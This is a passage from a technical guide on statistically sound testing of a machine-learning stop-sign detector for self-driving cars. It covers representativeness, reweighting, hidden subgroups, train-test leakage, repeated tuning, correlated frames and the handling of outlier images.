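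In the case study by Stefani and colleagues, the altitude differences between the two aircraft filled nearly 90% of the ranges, so coverage looked good. However, the proportions were far from the target and failed one of the two measures used. Most simulated encounters had altitude differences within 500 feet, whereas the engineers had assumed a broad bell curve as the target. Stefani and colleagues concede that real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences, so the mismatch was partly due to the assumed target. Engineers can use statistical tests to compare two sets of proportions, but not to check whether the target was right.

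In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) suggest using traffic surveys, weather archives and expert judgement to estimate how often road vehicles meet each condition. They treat these frequencies as uncertain and calculate a range instead of a single figure. A developer can do the same for the failure rate. If the night share is between 15% and 25%, the stop-sign component's failure rate is between 0.175% and 0.225%, and a cautious developer has to use the higher value.

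Conditions also depend on each other. In the worked example of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 40% of driving is urban and 30% is in adverse weather. Multiplying the two gives 12% for urban driving in adverse weather, but the correct figure is 15% because adverse weather is more common on the urban roads in their example. The weights therefore have to come from data on combinations of conditions, at least for conditions that tend to occur together.

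To test difficult conditions more heavily, the researchers in this example made night 1.25 times as likely in their set of 1,600 driving scenarios, which raises its share from 35% to about 40%. Yet they report an overall mismatch with real use of less than 0.5%. The most likely explanation is that they used the scenario set's own counts as the observations of real use. This is harmless in an illustration of the mathematics but would be circular in a safety argument. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues themselves warn that drawing both distributions from the same limited data can hide biases that they share.

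### Testing rare conditions more heavily

A random sample of real driving has the right proportions but contains few of the situations people worry about. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes recorded driving data as mostly common scenes, with rare or dangerous ones scattered thinly among them. If one stop sign in 1,000 stands in fog at night, a random sample of 100,000 stop-sign images will contain about 100 such cases. Even if the model gets all of them right, the upper bound on its error rate in those conditions is still 3%.

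Collecting extra images of rare conditions makes it easier to measure performance in those conditions, but it distorts the overall error rate. If the team knows how much it changed the proportions, it can correct the overall rate by weighting each image by its condition's share in use divided by that condition's share in the test dataset.

A dataset might have 50,000 day images and 50,000 night images. At the failure rates above, the component misses 50 signs by day and 300 by night, so the raw failure rate is 0.35%. If 30% of driving is at night, each day image gets a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each night image gets a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The weighted count is 50 × 1.4 + 300 × 0.6 = 250 misses, or 0.25%, as before.

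The enriched dataset also gives a more precise estimate. The standard error of the 0.25% is about 0.014 percentage points when half the images are taken at night, 0.016 with 30% and 0.024 with 10%. Night images contribute most of the uncertainty because the component fails on them more often, so adding night images reduces the uncertainty more than adding day images.

The binomial formula assumes that every image counts equally, so it cannot be used directly on the weighted count. A safe and simple method is to calculate an upper bound for each stratum, splitting the permitted error probability between the strata, and then add up the weighted bounds. For the half-and-half dataset, this gives an overall upper bound of about 0.29% at 95% confidence. A requirement that the share of night images be within 2 percentage points of the share encountered in use also has to apply to the weighted images,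 or every enriched dataset will fail it.

Testers can also choose images by how likely the component is to get them wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, cite work by Guerriero and colleagues that selects test cases this way and still gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy. This is possible because the testers know each item's probability of selection. That probability may be unknown if a car saves only "interesting" scenes, as in some of the collection schemes that Reis and colleagues review. The car's images are still useful for finding weaknesses, but testers can't confidently reweight them to estimate accuracy.

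Adding more examples of conditions that were rare in the training data may not be enough. In a pilot study by Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, uneven frequencies in the training data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of which features mattered to the model did not predict whether performance would fall or rise.

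### Subgroups hidden inside a label

A component can also fail on a group of images that the metadata do not distinguish. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found such a case in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured an overall AUC of 0.87 for an existing model on the label pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

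A radiologist who reviewed the errors of a model that detects pneumothorax noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on the 80% of pneumothorax cases in the test set that had a drain, and 0.77 on the rest. The model did worse on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger, and the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

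A stop-sign component might make a similar mistake. Many stop signs stand beside a white line painted across the road. A component that had learned to rely on the line would do well on most test images and badly at junctions where the line had worn away, and none of the six features would reveal the problem.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. The first is to write a fuller list of subgroups in advance and label the test items by subgroup. For hip fractures, this showed that a model detected 98.1% of all 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. That is about four misses, so the true miss rate for subtle fractures could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The difference from the overall rate is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain.

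The second way is to examine the errors for patterns, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. This can reveal things nobody expected, but a reviewer may not recognise a pattern, especially in a rare group.

The third method is to have a program cluster the images by the model's internal features and compare the clusters' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference. On X-rays of limbs, the same method failed to separate images with metal implants from the others (29% against 26%). *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering is likely to be limited because training tends to make a network ignore whatever is irrelevant to the label, so its internal features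 may no longer contain the difference a tester is looking for.

A test can show that a model performs poorly on a subgroup without showing why. For example, if many of the night images were also taken in rain, the rain may be causing the errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* addressed this problem in mammograms by analysing several characteristics together. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue, still raised the risk of a miss after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age.

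### Conditions that nobody listed

Every coverage figure is measured against a list of conditions, and the people who write the list may forget some. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, give an example from a system that identifies railway tracks in images. Its test data covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the only weather labels were sunny, cloudy and rainy. Adding artificial fog to the test images lowered the score for how well the system marked out each part of the scene from 57.7% to 43.9%. In a second experiment, artificial snow raised the miss rate of a stop-sign component from 3.3% to 32.6%. Because the snow was artificial, 32.6% is not a forecast of the miss rate on winter roads, but the increase is enough reason to photograph roads in real snow.

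The objection is correct, and more counting against the same list cannot resolve it. One partial remedy is to measure how much of the recorded driving the list of categories covers, as well as how much of the conditions of use the recorded driving covers. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) has both measures, and *What Did I Learn?* (2025) summarises them. If the list covers little of the recorded driving, cars are meeting situations that it does not describe. This works only if the people or programs sorting the recordings can choose "none of these". Otherwise they will put situations missing from the list into an existing category, such as labelling a foggy morning "cloudy".

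Other methods do not use a written list. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes one in which a model learns a compact numerical description of the images, and a program then tests combinations of regions within that description. But a model trained without images of fog is unlikely to have a region for fog, and a reviewer cannot easily match a numbered region to the conditions of use.

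A random sample of real driving gives better protection than a list of conditions, because the binomial bound on the overall failure rate does not depend on such a list. If 1% of stop signs stand in fog, about 1,000 of 100,000 randomly sampled stop sign images will show fog, whether or not anyone records it. A component that misses a fifth of them will have 200 misses from fog alone and fail the test. This is a good reason to keep a random core in every test dataset and add the enriched strata to it. The protection is weaker for rarer conditions, and there is none for fog if no images are collected in foggy weather.

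## Keeping test items unseen and independent

Extra images of fog strengthen a test only if the component has not trained on them and each image adds new information. A random split of video frames can violate both conditions, because near-identical frames from one drive end up in both the training and test datasets, and the test frames largely repeat one another.

Leakage occurs when information about test items reaches the component's development, and it can let an unsafe component pass. For example, a component might miss 0.22% of stop signs at new junctions, which is above the target of 0.2%, but only 0.02% at junctions in its training data. If 40,000 of the 100,000 test images come from familiar junctions, it will miss about 132 + 8 = 140 signs and pass, because the original limit is 149.

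Mistakes of this kind are common even among scientists. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found errors in 294 papers, and every review reported leakage. Their list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts of known cases do not give the share of all papers with leakage, because the list contains only reviews that found problems.

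### Finding copies

The simplest check compares file hashes, which are short codes computed from the bytes of each file. Identical files always have the same hash. The check is fast and needs no threshold, but it misses a copy of a photograph saved with different compression, because the hash changes. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) lists 13 pairs of sound recordings with practically identical waveforms but different file hashes, each pair split between training and test data.

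Small changes to an image change its perceptual hash only slightly. *Data Integrity*, part of the documentation for the dataset-checking toolkit DataEval, describes a common version. The program shrinks the image to a small square, converts it into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keeps only the coarsest ones. It then records one bit for each pattern, depending on whether the pattern is stronger or weaker than the median. The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ. Resaving a photograph or brightening it slightly changes few bits, if any. A plain perceptual hash can miss a mirrored or rotated copy, so DataEval also has a version that compares all eight orientations.

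The difference between the two kinds of hash can be large. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined datasets of malicious programs converted into images. In one dataset, after a simple random split, 44.3% of the test images had a duplicate in the training data. Removing identical files would have reduced this by 32.3 percentage points, leaving 12.

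Two photographs of the same junction may get quite different perceptual hashes. A program can find such pairs by comparing learned representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, used this method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10,000 test images each. They trained a small network, found the closest training image for every test image, and had a person look at the pairs, closest first, until 20 in a row were clearly different.

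This search found 286 test images in CIFAR-10 with a duplicate in the training data, and 891 in CIFAR-100. The better-known figures of 3.3% and 10% also include duplicates within the test sets. A search for identical images would have found none in CIFAR-10. On the test images with duplicates in the training data, one network had error rates of 0% for CIFAR-10 and 2.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% on the full test sets.

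Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source. The error rates of six networks rose by about 8% to 14% of their original values, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. For the stop-sign component, however, a 10% rise would increase its misses from 149 to about 164, and the component would fail.

Newer audits have found leakage in many other collections, including all seven that Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) examined in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*. They treated two images as near-identical if their representations had a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. This threshold gave almost no false alarms, but in a trial it caught only 16% of deliberately altered copies (rotated, cropped, recoloured and so on). Their counts are therefore low estimates, and a search that finds no copies is weak evidence that there are none. Road photographs also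 look more alike than holiday photographs, so a team working with them would have to choose its own threshold and check the closest pairs by eye.

Leakage doesn't always improve the score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images with identical copies in the training data, and 778 of these had a different label there. Two standard networks got about 30% of the 778 right, compared with more than 80% on the whole validation set, apparently because they had memorised the training labels. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found that 93% of the validation images in an aerial photograph collection were also in the training data, and that several published methods had reproduced wrong annotations from the training data.

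However, *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that removing near-duplicates from several test sets after training barely changed a large image model's results. The effect of duplicates evidently depends on the model and the number of copies. A developer can measure it by scoring the component with and without the duplicates, which takes almost no extra work once the search is done.

### Splitting by drive, place or patient

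Putting each group of related items entirely on one side of the split prevents these copies, which is better than searching for them. A group might be every frame from a drive, every image of a junction, or every scan of a patient. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of brain scans in which splitting by image slice inflated accuracy by 40% to 55% on smaller datasets.

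They also measured the effect on road images. They trained a detector on five driving sequences from Volvo Cars and tested it on two others, where it had a mean average precision of 0.486. When they copied 10% of the test images into the training data, the score rose to 0.595. When they copied all of them, it reached 0.835.

They used this to derive a test for leakage. A developer deliberately adds some test images to the training set, and if the score hardly rises, the split was probably leaking already. The score on their own split of KITTI rose only from 0.852 to 0.856. But an easy, clean dataset could give the same result, because a detector that starts at 0.852 has little room to improve. The perceptual hashes are more convincing, because over 27,000 pairs of training and test images in the KITTI split were within the usual threshold of 10 bits, compared with 47 in the Volvo data.

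Engineers who know about data leakage still encounter it. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten people at a carmaker. All six who worked on implementation had encountered leakage at some point, though in industry they had caught it well before production. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random. The interviewees recommended splitting by time and location, checking new images for similarity before adding them, and keeping an evaluation set that nobody can change.

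Splitting by drive does not keep test scenes independent if different drives pass the same places. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) studies NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark of recorded driving scenes in four cities. In its original split, 89.6% of the test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene. A new split by region reduced this to 0.2%. The researchers trained each driving model once on each split, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

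The three models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100) in places that were not in their training data. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For DiffusionDrive, which lost the most, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive in the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. It failed completely in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%. Two of the models had also drawn stretches of road that were not visible to any camera, which they must have memorised.

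Löwens and colleagues had earlier removed Pittsburgh from the training data and seen no drop in one model's score on a test with partly computer-generated views. They concluded that memorised places were an unlikely explanation for good driving scores. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. It is not yet known whether the effect persists with generated views, but a test dataset of photographs is more like the recorded scenes.

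Splitting by place can change the mix of locations in the test set. Moving whole regions raised Las Vegas's share of the NAVSIM test set from 33.5% to 55.6%, so a team that needs a failure rate for actual use would have to reweight the result. Where possible, the team should also leave a gap between training and test regions. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), which proposed similar splits for two other driving datasets, reports extra experiments excluding items within 60 metres of a training item, to test whether the remaining overlap at the borders affected the results.

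Some overlap is legitimate, because Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test items as leakage only if the claim concerns conditions without the same dependence. For example, a shuttle bus that will only drive one route can be tested on that route, provided the test drives were not used for training. A car sold throughout Germany needs to be tested at junctions that are not in its training data.

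The check compares the identifiers in the training data with those in the test data. No drive number, junction or patient number may appear in both. The check is only as reliable as the identifiers. In the infant recordings, no group appeared in both training and test data, but the groups did not correspond exactly to infants or recordings, so slices of one long recording still ended up in both. A similarity search after the split can catch such cases.

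### Preprocessing before the split

Developers usually prepare data before training, for example by filling in missing values, adjusting the brightness, selecting useful features or adding copies of rare items. If they prepare all the data before splitting it into training and test sets, the test items influence the component even though it never trains on them directly.

Kapoor and Narayanan give an example from political science. Several papers had claimed that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this and the errors in the other papers, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

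How much harm leakage does depends on the preparation step. Including the test images when calculating the average brightness of a million photographs will hardly matter. Adding copies of rare foggy images before a random split is much worse, because it puts the same image in both the training and test data. The safe order is to split first, calculate every setting from the training data alone, and apply the fixed settings to the test data. A reviewer can check this by deleting the test files and rerunning the preparation. If any setting changes, it was calculated using test data.

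### Repeated tuning against the test score

Information about a test dataset can also leak through its scores. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the stop-sign component, each with a true failure rate of exactly 0.002. Each version should miss about 200 signs, give or take 14. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would miss about 174 by luck. Versions of one component tend to miss the same signs, so the best version's lead would be smaller in practice. But a team that keeps whichever changes lower the number of misses is still partly fitting the component to the test images.

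Yet *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice. The same thing happens when AI agents improve themselves and check each change against one benchmark. In an experiment in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), one selection method adopted 71 changes that were not real improvements, even with 10,000 evaluation items. (Test items can also get into the training text of language models, which calls for different checks.)

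If the team fixes all 20 versions before the first test, the correction is simple. It divides the permitted error probability of 0.0001 by 20, and the limit drops from 149 misses to 140. More generally, *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the required number of test items as

n ≥ ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²),

where T is the number of versions, δ is the permitted probability of error and ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true rates. For 20 versions and δ = 0.0001, this means about 30% more items than for one version. Buying a fresh test dataset for every version would take about 26 times as many in total.

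The formula no longer holds once a score influences the next version. The harm depends on what the team learns. If an outsider reports only "pass" or "fail", and the team stops at the first pass, the limit of 140 is still valid for up to 20 attempts. The team will have heard only "fail" before any later attempt, so it cannot use the results to fit the next version to the quirks of the test images. The team learns more from an exact count of misses, and most from looking at the missed images.

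Public leaderboards have remained more reliable under repeated use than theory would suggest. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites one familiar explanation, that people respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best score. It shows that this protection can weaken when a benchmark reports several criteria, because there are many ways to be the best. Separate scores for rain, fog and night help developers find weaknesses, but developers should get them from a dataset other than the test dataset while they are still changing the component.

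The corresponding check is a log that records, for every use of the test dataset, the date, the version, who ran the test, what they saw and what they changed afterwards. Without this log, nobody can tell whether 140 misses came from the first attempt or the fiftieth. The log is more credible if someone outside the development team holds the data and runs the tests.

### What dependent frames are worth

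A test dataset without leakage can still contain less information than its size suggests. For example, 100,000 frames might come from 2,000 drives, with 50 frames each, and misses within a drive might have a correlation of 0.1. If a component with a miss rate at the limit of 0.002 misses the sign in one frame, it then has about a 10% chance of missing it in any other frame from that drive, compared with 0.2% if misses were independent.

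The design effect measures how much this dependence increases the variance of the measured failure rate. For groups of equal size it is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of frames per drive and ρ is the correlation within a drive. Here it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 100,000 frames are therefore worth about 100,000 / 5.9 ≈ 16,950 independent ones.

For 16,950 independent frames, a target of 0.002 and a confidence level of 99.99%, the binomial formula allows 14 misses. Multiplying by 5.9 gives the limit for the real dataset, 82 missed frames out of 100,000. A developer who ignored the dependence between frames would allow 149. The table shows the limit for other ways of collecting the same number of frames, with the correlation still at 0.1.

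| Drives | Frames per drive | Design effect | Worth in independent frames | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 100,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 52,600 | 129 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 5.9 | 16,950 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.9 | 9,200 | 43 |

Adding drives helps much more than adding frames per drive. The result is also sensitive to the correlation. With 2,000 drives and a correlation above about 0.42, the dataset is equivalent to fewer than 4,601 independent frames, the number needed for a component with no misses to pass. Neighbouring frames of the same half-hidden sign could well be that strongly correlated.

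The developer has to estimate the correlation, but a good component misses so few signs that the test provides little data for this. Setting a cautious value before the test, based on earlier drives, is safer. If several drives pass the same junction, the developer may have to group test items by junction instead of by drive.

Poh and colleagues resample whole drives instead of using the formula. They draw drives at random from their data, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the score. They do this 2,000 times and take the range that contains 95% of the results. This method works for drives of unequal length, but 2,000 repetitions are far too few for a confidence level of 99.99%, which depends on the most extreme result in 10,000.

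### After a test set has been exposed

The first step is to work out what leaked. If a few hundred test images were also in the training data, the developer can remove them from the training data and train again, which Ramos and colleagues recommend where possible. This takes computing time but leaves the test dataset intact. Removing the images from the test dataset instead avoids retraining, but they may be mostly of busy junctions, and the remaining images would then be less representative. With an overlap as large as NAVSIM's, hardly any test images would be left. Either way, the developer should choose which images to remove by whether they overlap, regardless of whether the component got them right.

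If developers have studied the missed images or tuned against the score many times, they should retire the test dataset. They can still use it as development data, but they will need a new test dataset, which in this example means another 2,000 drives and 100,000 labels.

A team can prepare for this by holding back a second test dataset from the start and using it once, for the final decision. If it has to come out of the same 100,000 frames, the limit on misses becomes much stricter. Half of the frames, from 1,000 drives with 50 frames each, are equivalent to about 8,470 independent frames. The binomial formula then allows 3 misses, which corresponds to 17 in the real 50,000 frames. The component would have to miss fewer than 0.035% of the signs, compared with the 0.082% allowed with the full dataset. The held-back images also become outdated over time.

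The third option is to limit what each query reveals. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, a program through which the developer queries the test data. For each query, it compares the result on the training data with the result on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the test items. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more results.

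Noise is a serious drawback when the target is 0.002, since an error of 0.1 percentage points would be half the target. For a final safety decision, a fixed number of pass-or-fail answers is easier to justify. Allowing 20 attempts on independent frames lowers the number of permitted misses from 149 to 140. The answers don't show developers why a version failed, so they need a separate development dataset to find out.

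## Deciding what to do with anomalous records

An anomalous record is a test item that differs markedly from the rest. Some look like mistakes, such as a completely black frame or an image of a sign half buried in snow. Removing an anomalous record can correct the failure rate or make it falsely low, depending on why the item is unusual. In contrast, a developer can remove a test image that also appears in the training data, whatever it shows.

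### Four kinds of anomalous record

| Kind | Example | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt file | A copying error has turned part of the photograph grey | Restore the original, or remove |
| Sensor or entry error | The lens cap was on, or the rain gauge was off and recorded 0 | Correct the entry, or remove if the fault cannot occur in use |
| Valid item outside the conditions of use | A junction in France, in a test for German roads | Remove, and allow for such inputs separately |
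| Valid rare item inside the conditions of use | A German stop sign half covered in snow | Keep |

Only the valid rare items must always stay. The failure rate is supposed to describe use, and the car will meet some snow-covered signs.

A photograph is often still usable when its record contains an entry error. In its guidance on statistics for clinical trials, the FDA asks for records that distinguish a missing value from zero. If a switched-off rain gauge records 0, a rainy image ends up in the dry stratum. The team should correct the weather record and keep the image.

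Cars can still cross the border after the French junction is removed from the test dataset. Kläs and colleagues therefore estimate how often the component will meet inputs outside its conditions of use and assume that it fails on all of them. With an estimate of 0.0005, the failure-rate target for the test falls from 0.002 to about 0.0015. For 100,000 images, the maximum number of misses allowed falls from 149 to about 106.

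In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) distinguish images included by mistake from unusual images that belong in the collection, and warn that the same search may find both. A nearly black frame could come from a covered lens or an unlit country road, and it may be impossible to tell which from the pixels. A person has to check the drive's records and the written conditions of use.

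### Range and format rules

The simplest checks need no statistics. A program tests whether each file opens, has the width and height that the camera produces, and has a possible time stamp and GPS position. The limits come from the camera's specification and the conditions of use, so they don't depend on the rest of the dataset. DataEval, the dataset-checking toolkit, supports such fixed limits for brightness and other measures.

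*A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality* (2025) describes CleanVision, a program with built-in checks for images that are too light, too dark, blurry or nearly uniform. It measures blur from the sharpness of edges and the spread of grey levels. Fog also softens edges, so a blur threshold that suits clear days may flag every foggy image.

Range rules miss anything that stays within the limits. A sharp, well-exposed photograph of a cow passes them all.

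### Simple statistics

When nobody knows the right limit, a program can derive one from the dataset. The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the lower quartile Q1 and the upper quartile Q3, which enclose the middle half of the values. The usual rule flags everything outside

Q1 − 1.5 × IQR to Q3 + 1.5 × IQR.

If the quartiles of brightness are 106 and 134, the IQR is 28, and the rule flags images below 64 or above 176.

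DataEval also offers the z-score, which is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, with a default limit of 3. A third option, the modified z-score, replaces the mean with the median:

0.6745 × |x − median| / MAD,

where MAD is the median distance from the median. Its default limit is 3.5.

These limits flag images even when nothing is wrong, so the number of flags does not estimate the number of faults. If brightness follows a bell curve, the IQR rule flags about 70 of 10,000 faultless images, the z-score about 27 and the modified z-score about 5. DataEval flags an image if any one measure exceeds its limit, so with 15 unrelated measures the IQR rule would flag about 1,000.

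DataEval's *Introduction to Data Cleaning* applies the z-score to 5,717 photographs that experts had curated for a competition. The program's output shows 1,301 flagged images, but the accompanying text gives 480, probably from an older version. Either number is far too many to delete without looking at them. Many of the images with unusually little variation had sky or water in the background, which is normal for photographs of aeroplanes.

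The z-score can also miss a fault because it is common. Suppose normal images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and a broken cable has turned 800 of the 10,000 images black. The black images lower the mean to about 110 and raise the standard deviation to about 38, so their z-score is only 2.9 and none is flagged. Their modified z-score is about 5.3, because the median and the MAD hardly change. A fixed rule such as "brightness of at least 5" would also catch all 800.

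DataEval now defaults to a newer "adaptive" limit, which its reference page describes in two ways. In one, the program calculates limits from both the z-score and the modified z-score and uses the wider one, which would not flag the 800 black images. In the other, it measures the spread separately above and below the median. A team should choose a rule by name and record the software version instead of relying on the default.

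A single limit for the whole dataset can also flag records mainly from one condition. If most images show daylight, a brightness limit will mainly flag night images. Separate limits for day and night avoid this, but psychologists disagree about a similar practice in experiments. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, warns that separate limits for each experimental condition produce too many false findings of a difference. A reply, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, points out that a common limit can make selection bias worse, so the choice should depend on how the bad data arise. Separate limits make sense for finding covered lenses. But if the team later compares day and night failure rates, it should check that the result does not depend on having used separate limits.

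### Isolation forests

An image may be unusual only in its combination of measures. An isolation forest examines several measures together. *LFreeDA* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious Windows programs, describes the method. The algorithm picks a measure at random and splits the images into two groups at a random value of that measure. It keeps splitting the groups in the same way until each image is alone. These splits form one tree, and the algorithm builds many trees. An image that takes few splits to isolate, on average, is probably an outlier.

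For example, 999 images might have a brightness between 80 and 160, and one might be black, with a brightness of 0. A random split between 0 and 160 has a 50% chance of landing below 80, which isolates the black image. If it lands higher, the next split has an even better chance of isolating it. Using brightness alone, it takes fewer than two splits on average to isolate the black image and about 13 to isolate an ordinary one.

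The user usually sets the threshold by stating the expected share of outliers. At 1%, the program flags 100 of 10,000 images, whether the dataset contains no faults or 500. *DECOR* (2025), which groups images of silicon wafers, uses a setting of 20% but reduces false alarms by flagging an image only if a second method agrees. If a person will review every flag, it may be better to flag an image when either method does, since a false alarm takes a few seconds to review and a missed fault stays in the dataset.

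An isolation forest can miss faults that occur in large groups, because the random splits also have to separate the faulty images from one another. It also misses faults that do not affect the chosen measures, so it still cannot detect the cow if those measures are only brightness, contrast and sharpness.

### Distance in a learned representation

To find the cow, a program needs a description of what each image shows. A neural network provides this as a list of numbers, as in the search for near-duplicates, but here the program looks for images whose lists are unusually far from all the others.

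Cleanlab, another data-checking toolkit, calculates each image's average distance to its nearest neighbours, ten by default. It flags distances above

Q3 + (1/s − 1) × IQR,

where s is a setting chosen by the user, and the quartiles come from the average distances of all images. Setting s to 0.4 gives the familiar multiplier of 1.5. DataEval instead sorts the images into clusters and flags those whose distance from the cluster centre is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the cluster's average. A third method, the local outlier factor, compares how densely packed an image's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. This helps with a small, loosely spread group such as night images.

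Outlier detection depends heavily on the network that converts the images into numbers. Gröger and colleagues added X-rays to a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles and searched for them with their program SelfClean. With a network trained on ImageNet, the AUC was 0.11, far worse than guessing, so the program mostly ranked ordinary photographs as more suspicious than the X-rays. One likely reason is that the X-rays resembled one another and formed a tight group. With a network trained on the mixed collection itself, the AUC was 0.98.

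*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) describes a simpler test that does not use neighbours. In the kind of network studied there, images unlike the training data tend to have representations of smaller magnitude. The test detected ImageNet photographs reduced to coarse blocks with an AUC of 0.99, and retina scans with an AUC of 0.95. However, being unlike the training data is a dangerous criterion for cleaning a test dataset. If the training data contained little snow, the test would tend to flag valid snowy images, which are also the ones the component is likely to get wrong.

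### How well the detectors compare

In *MacrOData*, the largest recent comparison, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) ran 14 methods on 2,446 datasets of tabular records. They ranked the methods on each dataset, with 1 as the best.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| OutFormer, a model trained in advance on many datasets | 4.84 |
| Local outlier factor | 6.20 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 6.68 |
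| Isolation forest | 9.56 |

Isolation forest came twelfth of the 14, although it was less sensitive to its settings than many other methods. It did better in *RIFT* (2026), which used the older benchmark ADBench. Its mean AUC on the smaller datasets was 0.756, marginally ahead of the new method that the paper proposes. Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench, with only 57 datasets, mostly contains outliers that stand out in many measures at once. Such outliers are easy to find, but a rare fault in a test dataset may not stand out in this way.

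The new ranking may not carry over to test images either. Each of its datasets has a training set of only normal records, which a team checking fresh data does not have. Ding and colleagues also dropped real datasets in which even a classifier trained on the correct answers could hardly separate the anomalies. Because the results depend so much on the data, a team would do better to add some known faults to a copy of its own dataset and see which methods find them.

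Evidence on images is less encouraging. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had 933 medical crowd workers check 16,577 photographs of skin diseases for several kinds of fault. About 4% of the images, or some 660, did not belong in the collection. In the 2023 study, SelfClean's automatic mode had identified less than 1% of the same collection as not belonging. The two studies may have used slightly different criteria, but the automatic search probably missed most of these images. Gröger and colleagues conclude that such images are fairly easy for people to find with precise instructions but difficult for current programs to detect. When reviewers have time to check only a few images, older outlier detection methods are competitive with newer ones.

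### What happens if the team deletes every flagged image

Suppose a test dataset has 10,000 images of signs, and the component fails to detect the sign in 20 of them. An isolation forest set to flag 1% of the images flags 100, including 12 of the failures. Reviewers find that 40 of the 100 are corrupt, for instance because a strip of the picture is missing. The component detects the sign in 38 of those and fails on two. The other 60 images are valid but rare, and the component fails on ten.

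| Decision | Images | Failures | Failure rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10,000 | 20 | 0.20% | 0.29% |
| Delete all 100 flagged images | 9,900 | 8 | 0.08% | 0.15% |
| Delete the 40 corrupt images | 9,960 | 18 | 0.18% | 0.27% |

Deleting 1% of the images removes 60% of the failures and brings the upper bound below the 0.2% target, so an unsafe component would appear to pass at 95% confidence. (At the stricter level of 99.99%, all three versions fail, because 10,000 images allow only five misses.) The component itself has not changed, and most of the apparent improvement comes from deleting valid images, on which it fails about one time in six.

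This mistake is easy to make because removing outliers is a routine step in preparing training data. OpenTeams' *dataeval Cleaning Tutorial* lists removing statistical outliers as a step in cleaning a dataset. DataEval's own *Acting on Results* advises treating a flag as "a prompt to investigate, not a verdict". If many flagged images come from the same drive or camera, the team should find out why, since the cause might be a faulty setup or the only fog in the dataset.

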